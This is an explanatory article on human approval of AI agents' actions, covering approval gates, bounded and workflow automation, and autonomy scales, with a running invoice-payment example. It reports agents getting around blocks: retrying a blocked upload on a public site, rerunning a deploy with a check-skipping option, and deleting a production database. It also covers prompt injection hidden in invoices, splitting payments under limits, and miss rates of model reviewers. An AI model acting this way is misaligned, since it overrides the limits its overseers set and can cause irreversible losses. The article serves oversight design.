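# Human approval of AI agents' actions under bounded and workflow automation

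## What human approval of an agent's action is

Human approval of an AI agent's action is a person's permission, which the agent needs before the action can take effect. An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a language model, that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by using other software. Some agents ask a person before every consequential step. Organisations can also let an agent act alone within limits they set in advance, or hand it a whole process, from the event that starts it to the finished result. These arrangements require a person's approval at different points, and some may not require it at all.

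The claim that a person must decide on every action an agent executes is easily confused with the claim that a person must decide only on certain kinds of action, such as those that are costly or hard to undo. The second claim can be true even if the first is false, and following the first takes much more work.

### From a goal to an executed action

A company might receive 400 supplier invoices a day by email and have an agent process them. For each invoice, the agent must read the attachment, find the matching purchase order, check that the goods arrived, enter the invoice in the accounts and pay the supplier.

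A language model can't do any of this alone because it only produces text. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, gives it a list of tools, such as functions to look up a purchase order or submit a payment. The model replies with a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and the values to pass to it. The harness runs the function and returns the result to the model, which produces the next call. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop as a cycle of perceiving, retrieving, planning, acting and observing. Harnesses in commercial use also cap the number of steps, the time and the cost, because the loop can otherwise run indefinitely.

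Suppose one invoice, from a packaging firm, is for €4,800. The model's first few calls fetch the attachment, the purchase order and the delivery record. Its last call is to the payment tool and gives an amount, an account number and a reference. The call is only text until the harness runs it. An approval gate makes the harness hold the call at this point, show it to a person, and run or discard it depending on the person's answer.

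Only calls that change something outside the agent are executed actions. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for running scientific computations with agents. The system lets agents read logs and query documentation freely, and applies its approval rules only to calls that change something. Some calls are harder to classify. Fetching a web page counts as reading, but it sends a request to somebody else's machine. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, needs approval for network requests but not for reading files, according to a case study in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). Small writes can matter too. In PegasusAI Studio, an agent may edit the user's project files without asking, but it must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, because such a write could change the agent's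 own permission settings. Similarly, when the invoice agent saves a new bank account number for the packaging firm, no money moves, but the save is an executed action because every later payment to that firm will go to the new account.

### What makes a yes an approval

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of research systems and commercial products, identifies runtime approval as the only kind of mechanism that pauses the agent and leaves a decision to a person. A pause is necessary, but some pauses achieve nothing, so several other conditions also matter.

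To approve an action, a person has to decide on a specific proposal, such as "pay €4,800 to this account for this invoice" rather than "handle the invoices". In CodeBuddy, permission to edit files lasts for the rest of the session, and permission to run a shell command can last permanently within a project. When a user first permits a file edit, they approve the edit on the screen. They also give a standing authorisation, which is permission given once for a whole class of actions, so later edits in that session can happen without anyone looking at them first.

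The person also needs the right to decide. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for enforcing company policy on agents, separates an agent's ability to start an operation from the organisation's authority to permit it. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026) similarly separates correctness from authority, since a model may have high confidence in a decision that it has no right to make. Likewise, a warehouse worker may know better than anyone that the packaging arrived but have no authority to release €4,800. In another of IMDA's case studies, the software company Dayos runs a support agent that closes low-risk tickets, including access requests, once the user confirms the proposed fix, with no engineer involved. That seems sensible for a password reset, but confirming that a fix works does not give a user the authority to grant access.

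Approval requests also differ in how much information they give the approver. A prompt might read only "Pay packaging supplier?" *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an experiment with four versions of an approval screen. The first shows a short description of the action, the second adds the exact values in the tool call, and the third adds the user's original authorisation and a full chronological log of events. The fourth reorganises the same facts for easier review. IMDA, however, advises organisations to keep requests short and clear and to leave out long logs and raw data. How much a clerk needs to see depends on the mistake she is supposed to catch. She can spot a wrong amount by comparing the tool call with the invoice, but she can spot a duplicate payment only by checking the history.

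A reviewer needs competence and time as well as information. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI in software security, requires that a reviewer be able to perform the task unaided and have longer to decide than a competent person needs. In his view, someone who cannot meet these conditions should not count as oversight. For a person approving 400 invoices a day, one minute each takes 6 hours 40 minutes, which is most of a working day, and three minutes each takes 20 hours. Ghanem's stricter condition is that reviewers form their own judgement before they see the machine's recommendation, to guard against automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without checking it enough). Approval given after reading the agent's proposal is still approval, though perhaps a weaker form of it.

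The approver must be free to refuse. Some products offer only "allow" and "deny". Others, according to the *Reframing LLM Agent Security* survey, also let the approver edit the action before approving it, so a clerk could correct a payment from €4,800 to €480 and then approve it. Freedom to refuse also depends partly on the workplace, because a working "deny" button doesn't make a clerk free to use it if every refusal counts against her at the end of the month.

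Finally, the software must be unable to proceed without the answer. An instruction in the agent's prompt to "ask before paying" doesn't ensure this, because the model may ignore it and the payment tool will still work. In *A Unified Policy Architecture*, approval lets the action continue, rejection terminates it, and a timeout either terminates it or leaves it on hold.

An auditor can inspect the software to check whether the screen shows a specific proposal, whether "deny" works, and whether the call waits for an answer. The other conditions, which are the reviewer's competence, time and freedom to say no, depend on the circumstances and can lapse without any change to the code. If a clerk has 400 payments to review, reads the first fifty and clicks through the rest, the software has worked correctly every time, but it would be odd to say that she approved all 400 in any sense that protects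 the company.

### Approval, veto, review and the stop button

People use "human oversight" to mean at least four different controls. They are easiest to tell apart by what happens to the €4,800 if the person does nothing.

When a payment needs the clerk's approval, no money moves until the clerk gives it. This may make the supplier wait, but the clerk's absence cannot cause a wrong payment.

Under monitoring with a veto, the agent announces a payment and the money leaves unless somebody objects in time. The payment therefore goes through even if nobody sees the notice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide, recommends this for medium-risk actions. The user gets a notification that does not block the agent and a brief window, such as 30 seconds, in which to cancel. Under the same guide, low-risk actions run with only a log entry, and high-risk actions wait for an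 explicit answer.

With review afterwards, the clerk checks all or a sample of yesterday's payments and discovers that the account belonged to somebody else. She can ask the bank to recall the money and have the company change the agent's rules before tomorrow's batch, but she cannot stop a payment that has already left. Zhou and colleagues blur the boundary between review and approval by using "post-execution review" to include cases where the agent acts and a person inspects the result before the system commits it. If the agent has prepared a bank file and the clerk inspects it before it goes to the bank, she is reviewing the preparation and approving the payment.

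A stop button halts the whole agent, so using it to block the packaging firm's invoice also holds up the other payments in the queue. It does nothing about money that the bank has already sent. Stopping the agent is reasonable when it has gone badly wrong, but it is a poor way to deal with one bad invoice.

Ghanem contrasts approval of each action with what he calls bounded autonomy, in which the machine acts inside a pre-authorised "envelope" of actions while a person can veto or halt it and audits a sample afterwards. He thinks most disputes about human oversight are about which of these two is meant. That seems right, at least about the wording, because a company could describe either arrangement as keeping a human in charge, even though the €4,800 waits for a person only when each action needs approval.

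### Reversible and irreversible actions

Late control is worth more when the action can be undone. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action, which depends on what the tool does and how hard the action is to roll back in practice. Who authorised the action makes no difference, so a finance director's signature does not make a payment easier to recover.

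One classification separates changes that are easy to undo, such as those to drafts, pending records and editable fields, from those that are hard to undo, such as final submissions, updates to authoritative records and payments. IMDA goes further and lists payments as irreversible, along with permanent deletions and sent messages. Whether a mistaken invoice payment can be recovered depends on the mistake. If the agent pays a supplier twice, the supplier will probably credit the second payment against the next invoice. If it pays a fraudster who has sent a convincing change of bank details, the money may well be gone. Since nobody can tell in advance which kind of mistake a payment might be, it makes sense to treat all payments as hard to reverse.

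Ghanem asks whether an action can be reversed on a timescale the organisation can tolerate. A recall that takes six weeks may not help a firm with payroll due on Friday. Reversibility is also separate from size. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they do if they are wrong. A €12 payment is about as irreversible as a €120,000 payment, but few companies would want the same person to review both for the same length of time.

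### Autonomy and authority

Strictly speaking, an approval gate makes an agent less autonomous, not less powerful. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement. It contrasts autonomy with agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends on the agent's tools. IMDA makes much the same distinction between autonomy and "action-space" or authority, the range of actions that the agent's tools and permissions allow.

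An agent can have high autonomy and little authority, or the reverse. If the invoice agent works without a supervisor and can read the mailbox and the accounts but has no payment tool, it has high autonomy and little authority, and the worst it can do is produce a bad list. It would have a great deal of authority and little autonomy if it had full access to the company's bank account but needed a person's approval for each transfer.

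An agent that needs approval to act is safe only as long as the person approving actually judges each request. Feng and colleagues make this point about company safety tests of whether an agent can earn money on its own. They argue that an agent that can do so and one that first needs a user to click "approve" pose similar risks if the click is easy to get. Removing the payment tool limits the worst the agent can do, while adding an approval step leaves that unchanged and relies on the user to refuse harmful actions.

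Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from the agent's capability and its environment. Safin and Balta accept the distinction but argue that in regulated work, the more autonomously an agent runs, the less it should be able to do, because people have fewer chances to correct its errors. This is a sound rule of thumb, though the curves they use to illustrate it are a sketch and not based on measurements.

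### Two scales of autonomy, and where they came from

To show that autonomy is a design choice, Feng and colleagues describe how five versions of an agent, all with the same model and tools, would handle the same request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States). Each version represents a level of autonomy, named after the user's role. Singapore's IMDA cites their essay for its own four-level scale. The table pairs each role with the nearest level on IMDA's scale.

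| User's role in Feng and colleagues | What the user does | Nearest level in IMDA's framework | What needs approval at IMDA's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plans and directs the work; the agent helps on request | Agent proposes, human operates | Every action |
| Collaborator | Shares planning and work with the agent; can take over at any time | Agent and human collaborate | Significant steps, such as making a payment |
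| Consultant | Gives expertise and preferences while the agent leads | No separate level | – |
| Approver | Resolves blockers, supplies passwords, signs off consequential actions | Agent operates, human approves | Critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount |
| Observer | Reads logs; has only an emergency off-switch | Agent operates, human observes | Nothing, though people may audit afterwards |

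The name "approver" for the fourth role is slightly misleading, because users approve actions at earlier levels too. An agent whose user is an operator may suggest an action, but it does not execute it until the user agrees. Agents at the second and third levels also turn to the user at consequential steps. The fourth level differs in that the agent contacts the user for little besides approval. The decline in human approval is easier to see on the Singapore scale. At either of its first two levels, the invoice clerk approves all 400 payments, and at the first she approves every other action too. At the third she sees only payments over the set amount and cases where something has failed, and at the fourth she approves none.

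Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever issues the request, and that user can be another AI system. An agent can therefore operate at the approver level without a person approving anything.

Scales of this kind are much older than language models. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms and sensors, set out ten levels of automation. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which grades the risks of company agents and adopts the five user roles, traces the history of such scales back to these levels. At the fifth level, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At the sixth, it informs the person in time to stop the action, so the scale already placed approval and veto one level apart.

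Aviation calls the two "management by consent", where the automation may act only once the pilot has agreed, and "management by exception", where it acts unless the pilot intervenes. An agent that waits for the clerk to agree works by consent, while one that gives her 30 seconds to object works by exception. Both fit within what aviation researchers call human-centred automation, which the National Academies, quoting a 1991 definition, describe as automation that works cooperatively with its human operators towards stated objectives.

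The labels for agents have not settled in the same way. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of competing definitions, includes a scale by Morris and colleagues that uses "consultant" for the AI at level two, whereas Feng and colleagues use it for the user at level three. "Level 4" means an agent that stops for sign-off on the five-role scale, but full autonomy on Ghanem's. Comparing two products by level number therefore requires knowing which scale each one uses.

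### Bounded automation and workflow automation

In bounded automation, an agent acts without asking, within limits that people set in advance. In workflow automation, an agent carries a multi-step process from trigger to result, with people involved at chosen points or not at all. Neither name is standard. Ghanem's "bounded autonomy" is close to bounded automation. IMDA's account of Dayos uses the phrase "bounded automation" for an approach the company may later consider for high-risk changes that its agent does not currently handle. *PegasusAI Studio* has three levels called assist, approve and autopilot. Even at "approve", the agent edits project files freely, but it needs confirmation for every computation it submits.

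Mixtures are to be expected, because "bounded" describes which actions the agent may take without asking, and "workflow" describes how much of the process it carries out. With only a bounded agent, the company could have a clerk open each invoice and pass it to the agent, which pays amounts under €500 alone and asks for approval of the rest. With only workflow automation, each incoming email could start the agent, which would do all the matching and bookkeeping but need approval for every payment. The company could also combine the two, so that an email starts the agent and it pays amounts under €500 alone. The agent carries out the same process in the last two arrangements, but letting it make the smaller payments alone reduces the clerk's approvals from 400 payments a day to only those of €500 or more.

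## Bounded automation and permission given in advance

Suppose the company with 400 invoices a day sets a limit of €5,000. The agent may pay invoices up to that amount, including the €4,800 one from the packaging firm, without the clerk seeing them, but it must ask her to approve larger ones. If 90% of invoices fall within the limit, the agent makes 360 payments a day on its own and the clerk reviews the other 40.

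### How software checks a limit

Before the harness runs a payment call, it now compares the call with a set of rules. It checks whether the agent may use the payment tool and pay from this account (the supplier account, say, but not payroll). It compares the amount with the €5,000 limit. It also needs a record of earlier payments to tell whether this one would exceed the number allowed per hour or the total allowed per week. Finally, it checks that the permission hasn't expired.

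If the call passes every check, the harness runs it. If a check fails, the harness either refuses the call or holds it for a person, and the company has to choose which in advance. An €8,000 invoice is ordinary business, so the clerk should see it. A call to delete the accounts should fail, because sending it to the clerk would only risk her approving it by mistake. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a category of "hard denies" for such cases. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the agent's automatic reviewer should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave automatic mode or run the command personally. The Australian Signals Directorate and agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom recommend in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* that, in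 uncertain cases, agents stop and escalate to a human reviewer by default.

After a refusal, the agent may try something else, since it receives the refusal as the result of its call. In one incident inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The automatic reviewer blocked that attempt. The harness has to check every new attempt as strictly as the first, including attempts that follow an ordinary technical failure.

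### Why the check sits outside the agent's instructions

The company could instead write "never pay more than €5,000 without asking" in the agent's prompt. Many products offer a similar option, a file of written rules that the agent reads at the start of a session. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* argues that such rules amount to self-compliance, because an attacker may have manipulated the same model that interprets them.

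An agent that processes invoices has to read whatever a supplier sends, so an attacker can use an invoice to try to get around the agent's €5,000 limit. An attachment could contain hidden text claiming that the finance department has raised the limit to €50,000. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The model might act on the text or ignore it. A line of code that compares the amount with €5,000 doesn't read the attachment, so the hidden text can't affect it.

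A check can also fail without an attacker if the agent can switch it off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case where a command to deploy software failed a preliminary check and the agent reran it with an option that skips the check. Rules the agent can edit have the same weakness, which is why the Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges.

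An outside check enforces only the limits that someone has written. The same guidance describes an agent with broad permission to write to company devices so that it can install security patches. An insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. The permission was too broad, and moving the check would not have helped.

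### Sandboxes and project folders

Coding agents often work inside a sandbox, a restricted environment in which a program can reach only certain files and may have no network access. The agent acts freely inside the sandbox but needs approval for actions that would reach outside it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* examined 21 products in April 2026 and found limits on scope in 16 and approval at run time in 15.

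Useful work often requires actions outside the boundary. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because people must configure each new capability and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. In Claude Code's automatic mode, the agent may read files and edit those in the project folder without review. Version control keeps earlier copies of the project, so a developer can inspect and undo a bad edit. Shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere on the machine require a further check.

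*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) also lets the agent manage project files on its own. Users can turn off confirmation for routine shell commands, but they must still confirm every computation, because computations run on machines that many researchers share. The agent runs under the user's own account and credentials, so no approval can give it access to resources that the user cannot access.

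This arrangement can be quick. In one case study, an agent was reconstructing the first images of the M87 black hole, and two runs failed because some software packages they needed didn't exist. With the user's approval, the agent rebuilt the packages and resubmitted the work. The third run finished all 55 jobs less than an hour after the first failure.

Thareja and colleagues have nevertheless not moved any class of action to their "autopilot" setting. They first want evidence that agents can carry out a class of action, such as resubmitting repaired work, without human correction. The system gathers this evidence by recording what happens after each failed run and asking the user whether the agent's suggestion fixed the problem. They had no answers to report at publication, so they have set the present boundary by judgement.

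### A minimum level that the model cannot lower

Some companies may want a model to help decide which cases go to a person. In *Governed Agentic Process Automation*, Pacella, Papadia and Giliberti (2026) tested a way to let a model do this while guaranteeing that certain cases always go to a person. Their test case was account setup for new employees at a contact-centre company. For each employee, a language model proposed one of three levels of control: standard, enhanced, or human approval required. Under the company's policy, human approval was required for anyone with high data access who was also a manager, an executive or a contractor.

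The software computes the policy's minimum from checked fields in the employee's record and then uses whichever is stricter, the minimum or the model's proposal. If π(e) is the level that the model proposes for employee *e* and r(e) is the minimum, the software carries out

g(e) = max(π(e), r(e)).

When the model's answer is unusable, such as a level that doesn't exist, the software falls back on a fixed rule whose result is also at least r(e), so g(e) ≥ r(e) whatever the model produces. If the result is "human approval required", the software holds the sensitive account changes until a person approves them. When several rules apply, the software follows the strictest. In an invoice system built this way, the rule on amounts could allow a €4,800 payment without approval, but the system would still hold the payment if a rule on new bank accounts required approval.

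The test used 166 synthetic employee profiles, which the company supplied and judged realistic. The policy required human approval for 43 of them. Without the minimum, a small model called Qwen2.5 sent none of the 43 to a person. It proposed "enhanced" for all of them, a level that indicates raised risk but is one below human approval. Its accuracy on whether a case needed human approval was still 74%, because the other 123 profiles didn't need it. A second small model, llama3.1, sent all 43 to a person, along with 10 that didn't need it. With the minimum in force, all 43 cases reached a person with either model.

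That last result follows from the design, as Pacella and colleagues acknowledge. They took the correct answers and the minimum from the same policy, so a perfect score shows only that the software applied the rule. The failures without the minimum are more informative, but they don't quite support the paper's conclusion that companies can't rely on prompts, because no version of the test gave the models the policy. The study shows that a model left to its own judgement may draw the line in a different place from the company, but not how often a model breaks a rule stated in its prompt.

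In one typical run with Qwen2.5, the software raised the model's proposal for 143 of the 166 profiles. The paper concedes that a simple rule could have made this decision without a model. But it argues that the arrangement is useful because models are taking over such decisions anyway, and because companies can let models decide cases that policy doesn't cover.

The guarantee also doesn't prevent needless approvals. The software never lowers a proposal, so llama3.1 still sent eight people's accounts for approval unnecessarily. The guarantee also depends on the record and the policy being correct. If somebody enters a contractor as an ordinary employee with no managerial role, the software will compute and enforce the wrong minimum.

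### From one payment to a class of payments

Before the limit was set, the clerk decided whether to pay the packaging firm's €4,800 invoice on the day it came. Now the finance director might decide in January that the agent may pay any matching invoice under €5,000 for the rest of the year. A different person makes the decision, months earlier and for a whole class of payments. One can doubt whether she has approved the €4,800 payment at all, since she has never seen the invoice and may never have heard of the supplier.

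The change has advantages. The director can study a year of past invoices, choose the limit carefully and test it. The clerk can also give each remaining case more time, since 40 approvals at ten minutes each take as long as 400 at one minute each.

However, one mistake can now affect many more payments. If the clerk misreads a delivery note, the company makes one wrong payment, but if the agent's matching rule treats every partial delivery as complete, the mistake can affect up to 360 payments in a day, and 1,800 in a five-day week if nobody checks the log before Friday. The limit on single payments would still allow a total of up to €1.8 million a day if every invoice were close to the limit, although a real total would be much lower.

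People may also give wider permissions than they intend. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule to allow some shell commands. It also reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed a general interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can do almost anything a shell command can. A user who writes such a rule may be thinking of the harmless script they are about to run.

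*Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026), a software engineer's guide to working with coding agents, describes "permission laundering", in which people tire of approving actions and grant far more access than the work needs. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* adds that clicks on "always allow" only widen the agent's scope, because products have no systematic way to narrow it. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database, which the survey attributes to a sandbox that gave the agent write access to live resources during development work.

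### Small payments that add up

Splitting a payment can also get it past a limit on single payments. If a supplier is owed €18,000, a single payment would go to the clerk, but four payments of €4,500 would each pass the check. This can happen without anyone intending it, since the supplier may bill in instalments or the agent may find that smaller payments go through after the large one is held up.

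The obvious remedy is to cap totals as well. With a cap of €10,000 per supplier per week, the first two payments pass and bring the total to €9,000. The third would bring it to €13,500, so the harness holds it for the clerk. Her screen shows €4,500, but she also needs to see the earlier payments to understand why the request reached her.

Each way of counting leaves a gap. Four payments in four different weeks stay under a weekly cap, and a supplier with two entries in the accounts gets two caps. The company can close some of these gaps by also totaling payments by purchase order and by destination bank account. If the agent submits all four payments at once and the harness checks each against the week's total before recording any of them, every check uses a total of zero. The harness therefore has to reserve each amount as it checks it. Tight caps also add to the clerk's 40 approvals, because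 a supplier with many small, legitimate invoices will keep reaching them.

Coding agents pose a similar problem because they can spread a harmful operation over several commands that each look harmless. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's reviewer treats commands chained on one line as a single action, and if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer assesses what the script would do. This helps when one command or script contains the whole operation. Payments made on different days need to be checked against a stored total or by a person who looks at the whole sequence.

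### Permissions that outlive their reasons

The director based the €5,000 limit on conditions in January, when the suppliers were familiar, their bank details were stable, and the company had tested a particular model. By June, the packaging firm may have a new owner, fraudsters may be sending more fake invoices, and the vendor may have replaced the model. The permission will still be in the system, with nothing to show that it may be out of date.

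In one scenario described by the Australian Signals Directorate, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finances, email and contracts, and evaluates the permissions only when it deploys the agent. An attacker later compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's access. The attacker can then change contracts and approve payments without triggering alerts, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent appears to have done the work. In another scenario, a customer-support agent keeps relying on stored "allow" decisions for account changes that should require a fresh check each time.

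Expiry dates are a simple defence against outdated permissions. If a permission lapses every three months, somebody has to consider it again. But the expiry date doesn't depend on when circumstances change, so a permission can be out of date after a week and remain valid for the rest of the three months. The director may also renew it out of habit.

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes linking an agent's permission to the evidence that supports it. A person or organisation sets a ceiling on what the agent may ever do. The software works out what current evidence justifies within that ceiling, and reassesses when something relevant changes. A trading agent whose tests assumed calm markets might lose the right to trade alone during a crash, even though its model and credentials haven't changed. It might then need human approval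 for each trade, or be allowed only to recommend trades.

The timing of the check matters because an agent's authority can change after an order is authorised. In Shajari's example, the software authorises an order under version 41 of the agent's authority and queues it. While the order waits, new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit, and the version number becomes 42. Software that treats everything in the queue as already authorised would still send the order. In Shajari's design, the last component before the market compares the two version numbers and rejects the order. An ordinary human approval can become outdated in the same way. If a clerk approves a payment at nine and the bank file leaves at five, the supplier's email account may have been hacked in between.

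Shajari tested the design only in simulated trading, and it requires someone to list the conditions that matter and find a way to observe them. Market volatility is easy to measure, but a company has no similar way to measure whether its suppliers are still honest. It would probably use automatic conditions where it has good data, and rely on expiry dates and spot checks for much of the permission it gives.

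### What a model reviewer sees and decides

Fixed rules handle amounts and destinations well, but some requests have to be judged by their meaning. Deleting a folder, for example, may be what the user asked for or a serious mistake. A model reviewer is a second AI model that allows or blocks an agent's proposed actions in place of a person. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* found no product in April 2026 that relied on a model to judge whether actions matched the user's intent. That finding is now out of date, because in August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode", which relies on a model in this way, the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a feature called Auto-review, which Osmani describes as a separate reviewer agent that takes over the final approval at the sandbox's boundary.

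The auto mode reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations because the agent might produce a persuasive but wrong reason for an action. It also withholds the tools' output, since web pages and files can contain hidden instructions. As a result, the reviewer can't always tell where a detail came from. A reviewer for an invoice agent, for example, could read the clerk's instruction to pay today's invoices and the call to pay €4,800 to a certain account, but could not check the account number against the invoice. Anthropic has since given the reviewer some facts about the agent's environment, such as whether a code repository is public.

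The reviewer works in two stages. First it gives a quick yes or no on each action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, it looks again and reasons step by step, which clears most of the false alarms. It compares the action with more than twenty rules on what to block, then with a list of exceptions, and then with what the user has authorised. Each refusal sent to the agent includes a reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops and hands over to a person.

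### How often model reviewers are wrong

A reviewer can let a harmful action through or block a harmless one. Published rates of these errors for auto mode vary widely with the test. The last row of the table comes from besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a secondary account of a stress test.

| Test of auto mode | Actions | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked | Source |
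|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic staff | 10,000 | – | 0.4% | Anthropic |
| Real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions | 52 | 17% | – | Anthropic |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% | – | Anthropic |
| Dangerous commands from a study with paid testers | 1,053 | 11% | – | Anthropic |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | – | 7% | – | Anthropic |
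| Stress test with ambiguous tasks | 253 | 81.0% | 19.8% | besthub.dev |

The 17% comes from the most realistic harmful cases, and Anthropic calls it "the honest number". With only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't clearly agreed to overwrite its history.

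The stress test targeted this weakness. In four routine jobs, such as removing old branches of code or cancelling a computing task, it placed things the agent was allowed to touch right beside things it was not. The 81% figure is therefore a poor estimate for everyday use, though still a useful warning about vague instructions. The reported figures also imply that 51 of the 115 missed actions never reached the reviewer because earlier rules had let them through, so a better reviewer model would not have stopped them.

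Anthropic interprets its own comparisons as favourable to auto mode. In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the people who saw the same commands stopped 13.6%. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. Because these percentages cover only flagged sessions, which a model then graded, they don't give the rate of harm in ordinary use. People also choose which mode to work in, and they may choose differently for risky tasks.

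For Codex, the available figures come from a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The test ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. Attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, compared with 19.03% when the same model had full access, so Auto-review seems to have prevented about two thirds of the successful attacks. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode, but attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so the Claude result is little evidence of how well the reviewer works. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the figures.

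### What a person's approval adds

A model reviewer estimates what the user would permit from what the user has already said, while a person can grant new permission. If a user types "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the reviewer has no way to know whether it is the right job. The user can look at the name and approve the cancellation, and that approval is consent even if the decision later turns out to be bad.

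*Reframing LLM Agent Security* argues that a more capable model would not remove this difference, because the missing information is in the user's head and not in the prompt. That seems right for consent and for how much risk the user will accept, but it is less convincing for ordinary errors. Noticing that an account number differs from the one on the invoice doesn't require knowing what anyone wants, and a model that could read both might well do it more reliably than a tired clerk.

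The survey also points out that an attacker who can manipulate the agent may be able to manipulate the reviewer in the same way. Withholding web pages and files from the reviewer reduces this danger. A person reviewing the request can also be deceived, but hidden text written to steer a language model is unlikely to work on her. The company can also make her responsible for the payment, which may give her authority that no model has.

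All of this depends on the person actually considering the request. Anthropic reports that its users accept nearly every permission prompt, but it still advises them to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In the invoice office, the clerk may know that the packaging firm telephoned yesterday to warn customers about forged emails. The call isn't in any log, so neither the €5,000 limit nor a model reviewer's decision would reflect it, and nobody would ask the clerk about a €4,800 invoice because it is under the limit.

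## Workflow automation and where approval sits in a sequence

The company now has the agent handle the whole process, from receiving the email to sending the payment. It has also replaced the €5,000 limit with a check at the end, where the clerk must approve every payment before the agent releases it. A forged email then arrives that looks like a routine message from the packaging firm, with the €4,800 invoice attached and a note saying that the firm has changed banks. The agent processes it in six steps.

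| Step | What the agent does | What changes outside the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Takes the supplier, amount and account number from the email and attachment | Nothing |
| Match to the order | Compares the invoice with the purchase order and delivery record | Nothing |
| Check the supplier | Looks up the firm in the list of approved suppliers | Nothing |
| Update bank details | Saves the new account number in the supplier's record | Later payments will go to the new account |
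| Schedule | Adds the payment to today's bank file | The payment joins a queue, but the company can still withdraw it |
| Release | Sends the file to the bank | The money leaves |

The order is genuine, the goods arrived, the supplier is on the approved list and the amount is right. Only the account number is wrong. If the clerk's screen at release reads "Packaging firm, €4,800, matches order", she will see no reason to refuse and will approve the payment, so the money will go to the fraudster even though the approval step worked.

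### Fixed routes and routes the agent chooses

The company can define the six steps itself, so that the software takes every invoice along the same route and calls a language model only where it needs one, such as to read the attachment. Or it can give an agent a goal and some tools and let it work out the steps. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* points out that new sub-goals come up during such a task and outside conditions change, so a user can't specify every permission in advance. For example, an invoice in Swiss francs needs an exchange rate. An agent that plans its own steps can look one up, but a fixed workflow will stop or fail unless somebody has added a branch for that case.

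In a fixed workflow, an engineer can trace every route to a payment and confirm that each one requires a clerk's approval. This is harder when an agent chooses its own steps, because it may find a route nobody thought of, such as sending the money through a refund tool that doesn't require approval. The company then can't rely on the order of the steps, so it has to require approval on every tool that can move money.

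### Approving the design

A finance director who approves the design of a fixed workflow gives standing authorisation for a process. She knows which steps will run, in what order, and where a person comes in, but she hasn't seen any of the invoices it will process. After she signs, what the model reads in each attachment can vary, and somebody may later edit the workflow.

In *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, Cheng and Cheng (2026) argue that designers usually build approval rules into each workflow separately, which duplicates work and makes the rules inconsistent. They propose a shared approval service that every workflow calls. Its rules specify when a person must decide, who that person is, what kind of decision they make and how the request reaches them. The agent sends its proposed action and waits for an answer such as approve, reject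 or defer. If the rules don't call for a person, the service can answer by itself, so an approval doesn't always mean that a person reviewed the action. The reply states whether a person or an automated process decided, but an auditor would need the company to keep that information.

### Approving the plan

Some agents write a plan for the task at hand and wait for the user to approve it. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), a study of spreadsheet agents, describes a "plan mode" in which the agent asks clarifying questions, presents a plan, and starts editing only after the user accepts it. *Osprey* (2025) applies this approach to particle accelerator control systems. Its agent produces a complete plan before it calls any tool, and operators can approve, edit or reject individual steps before anything changes in the machine.

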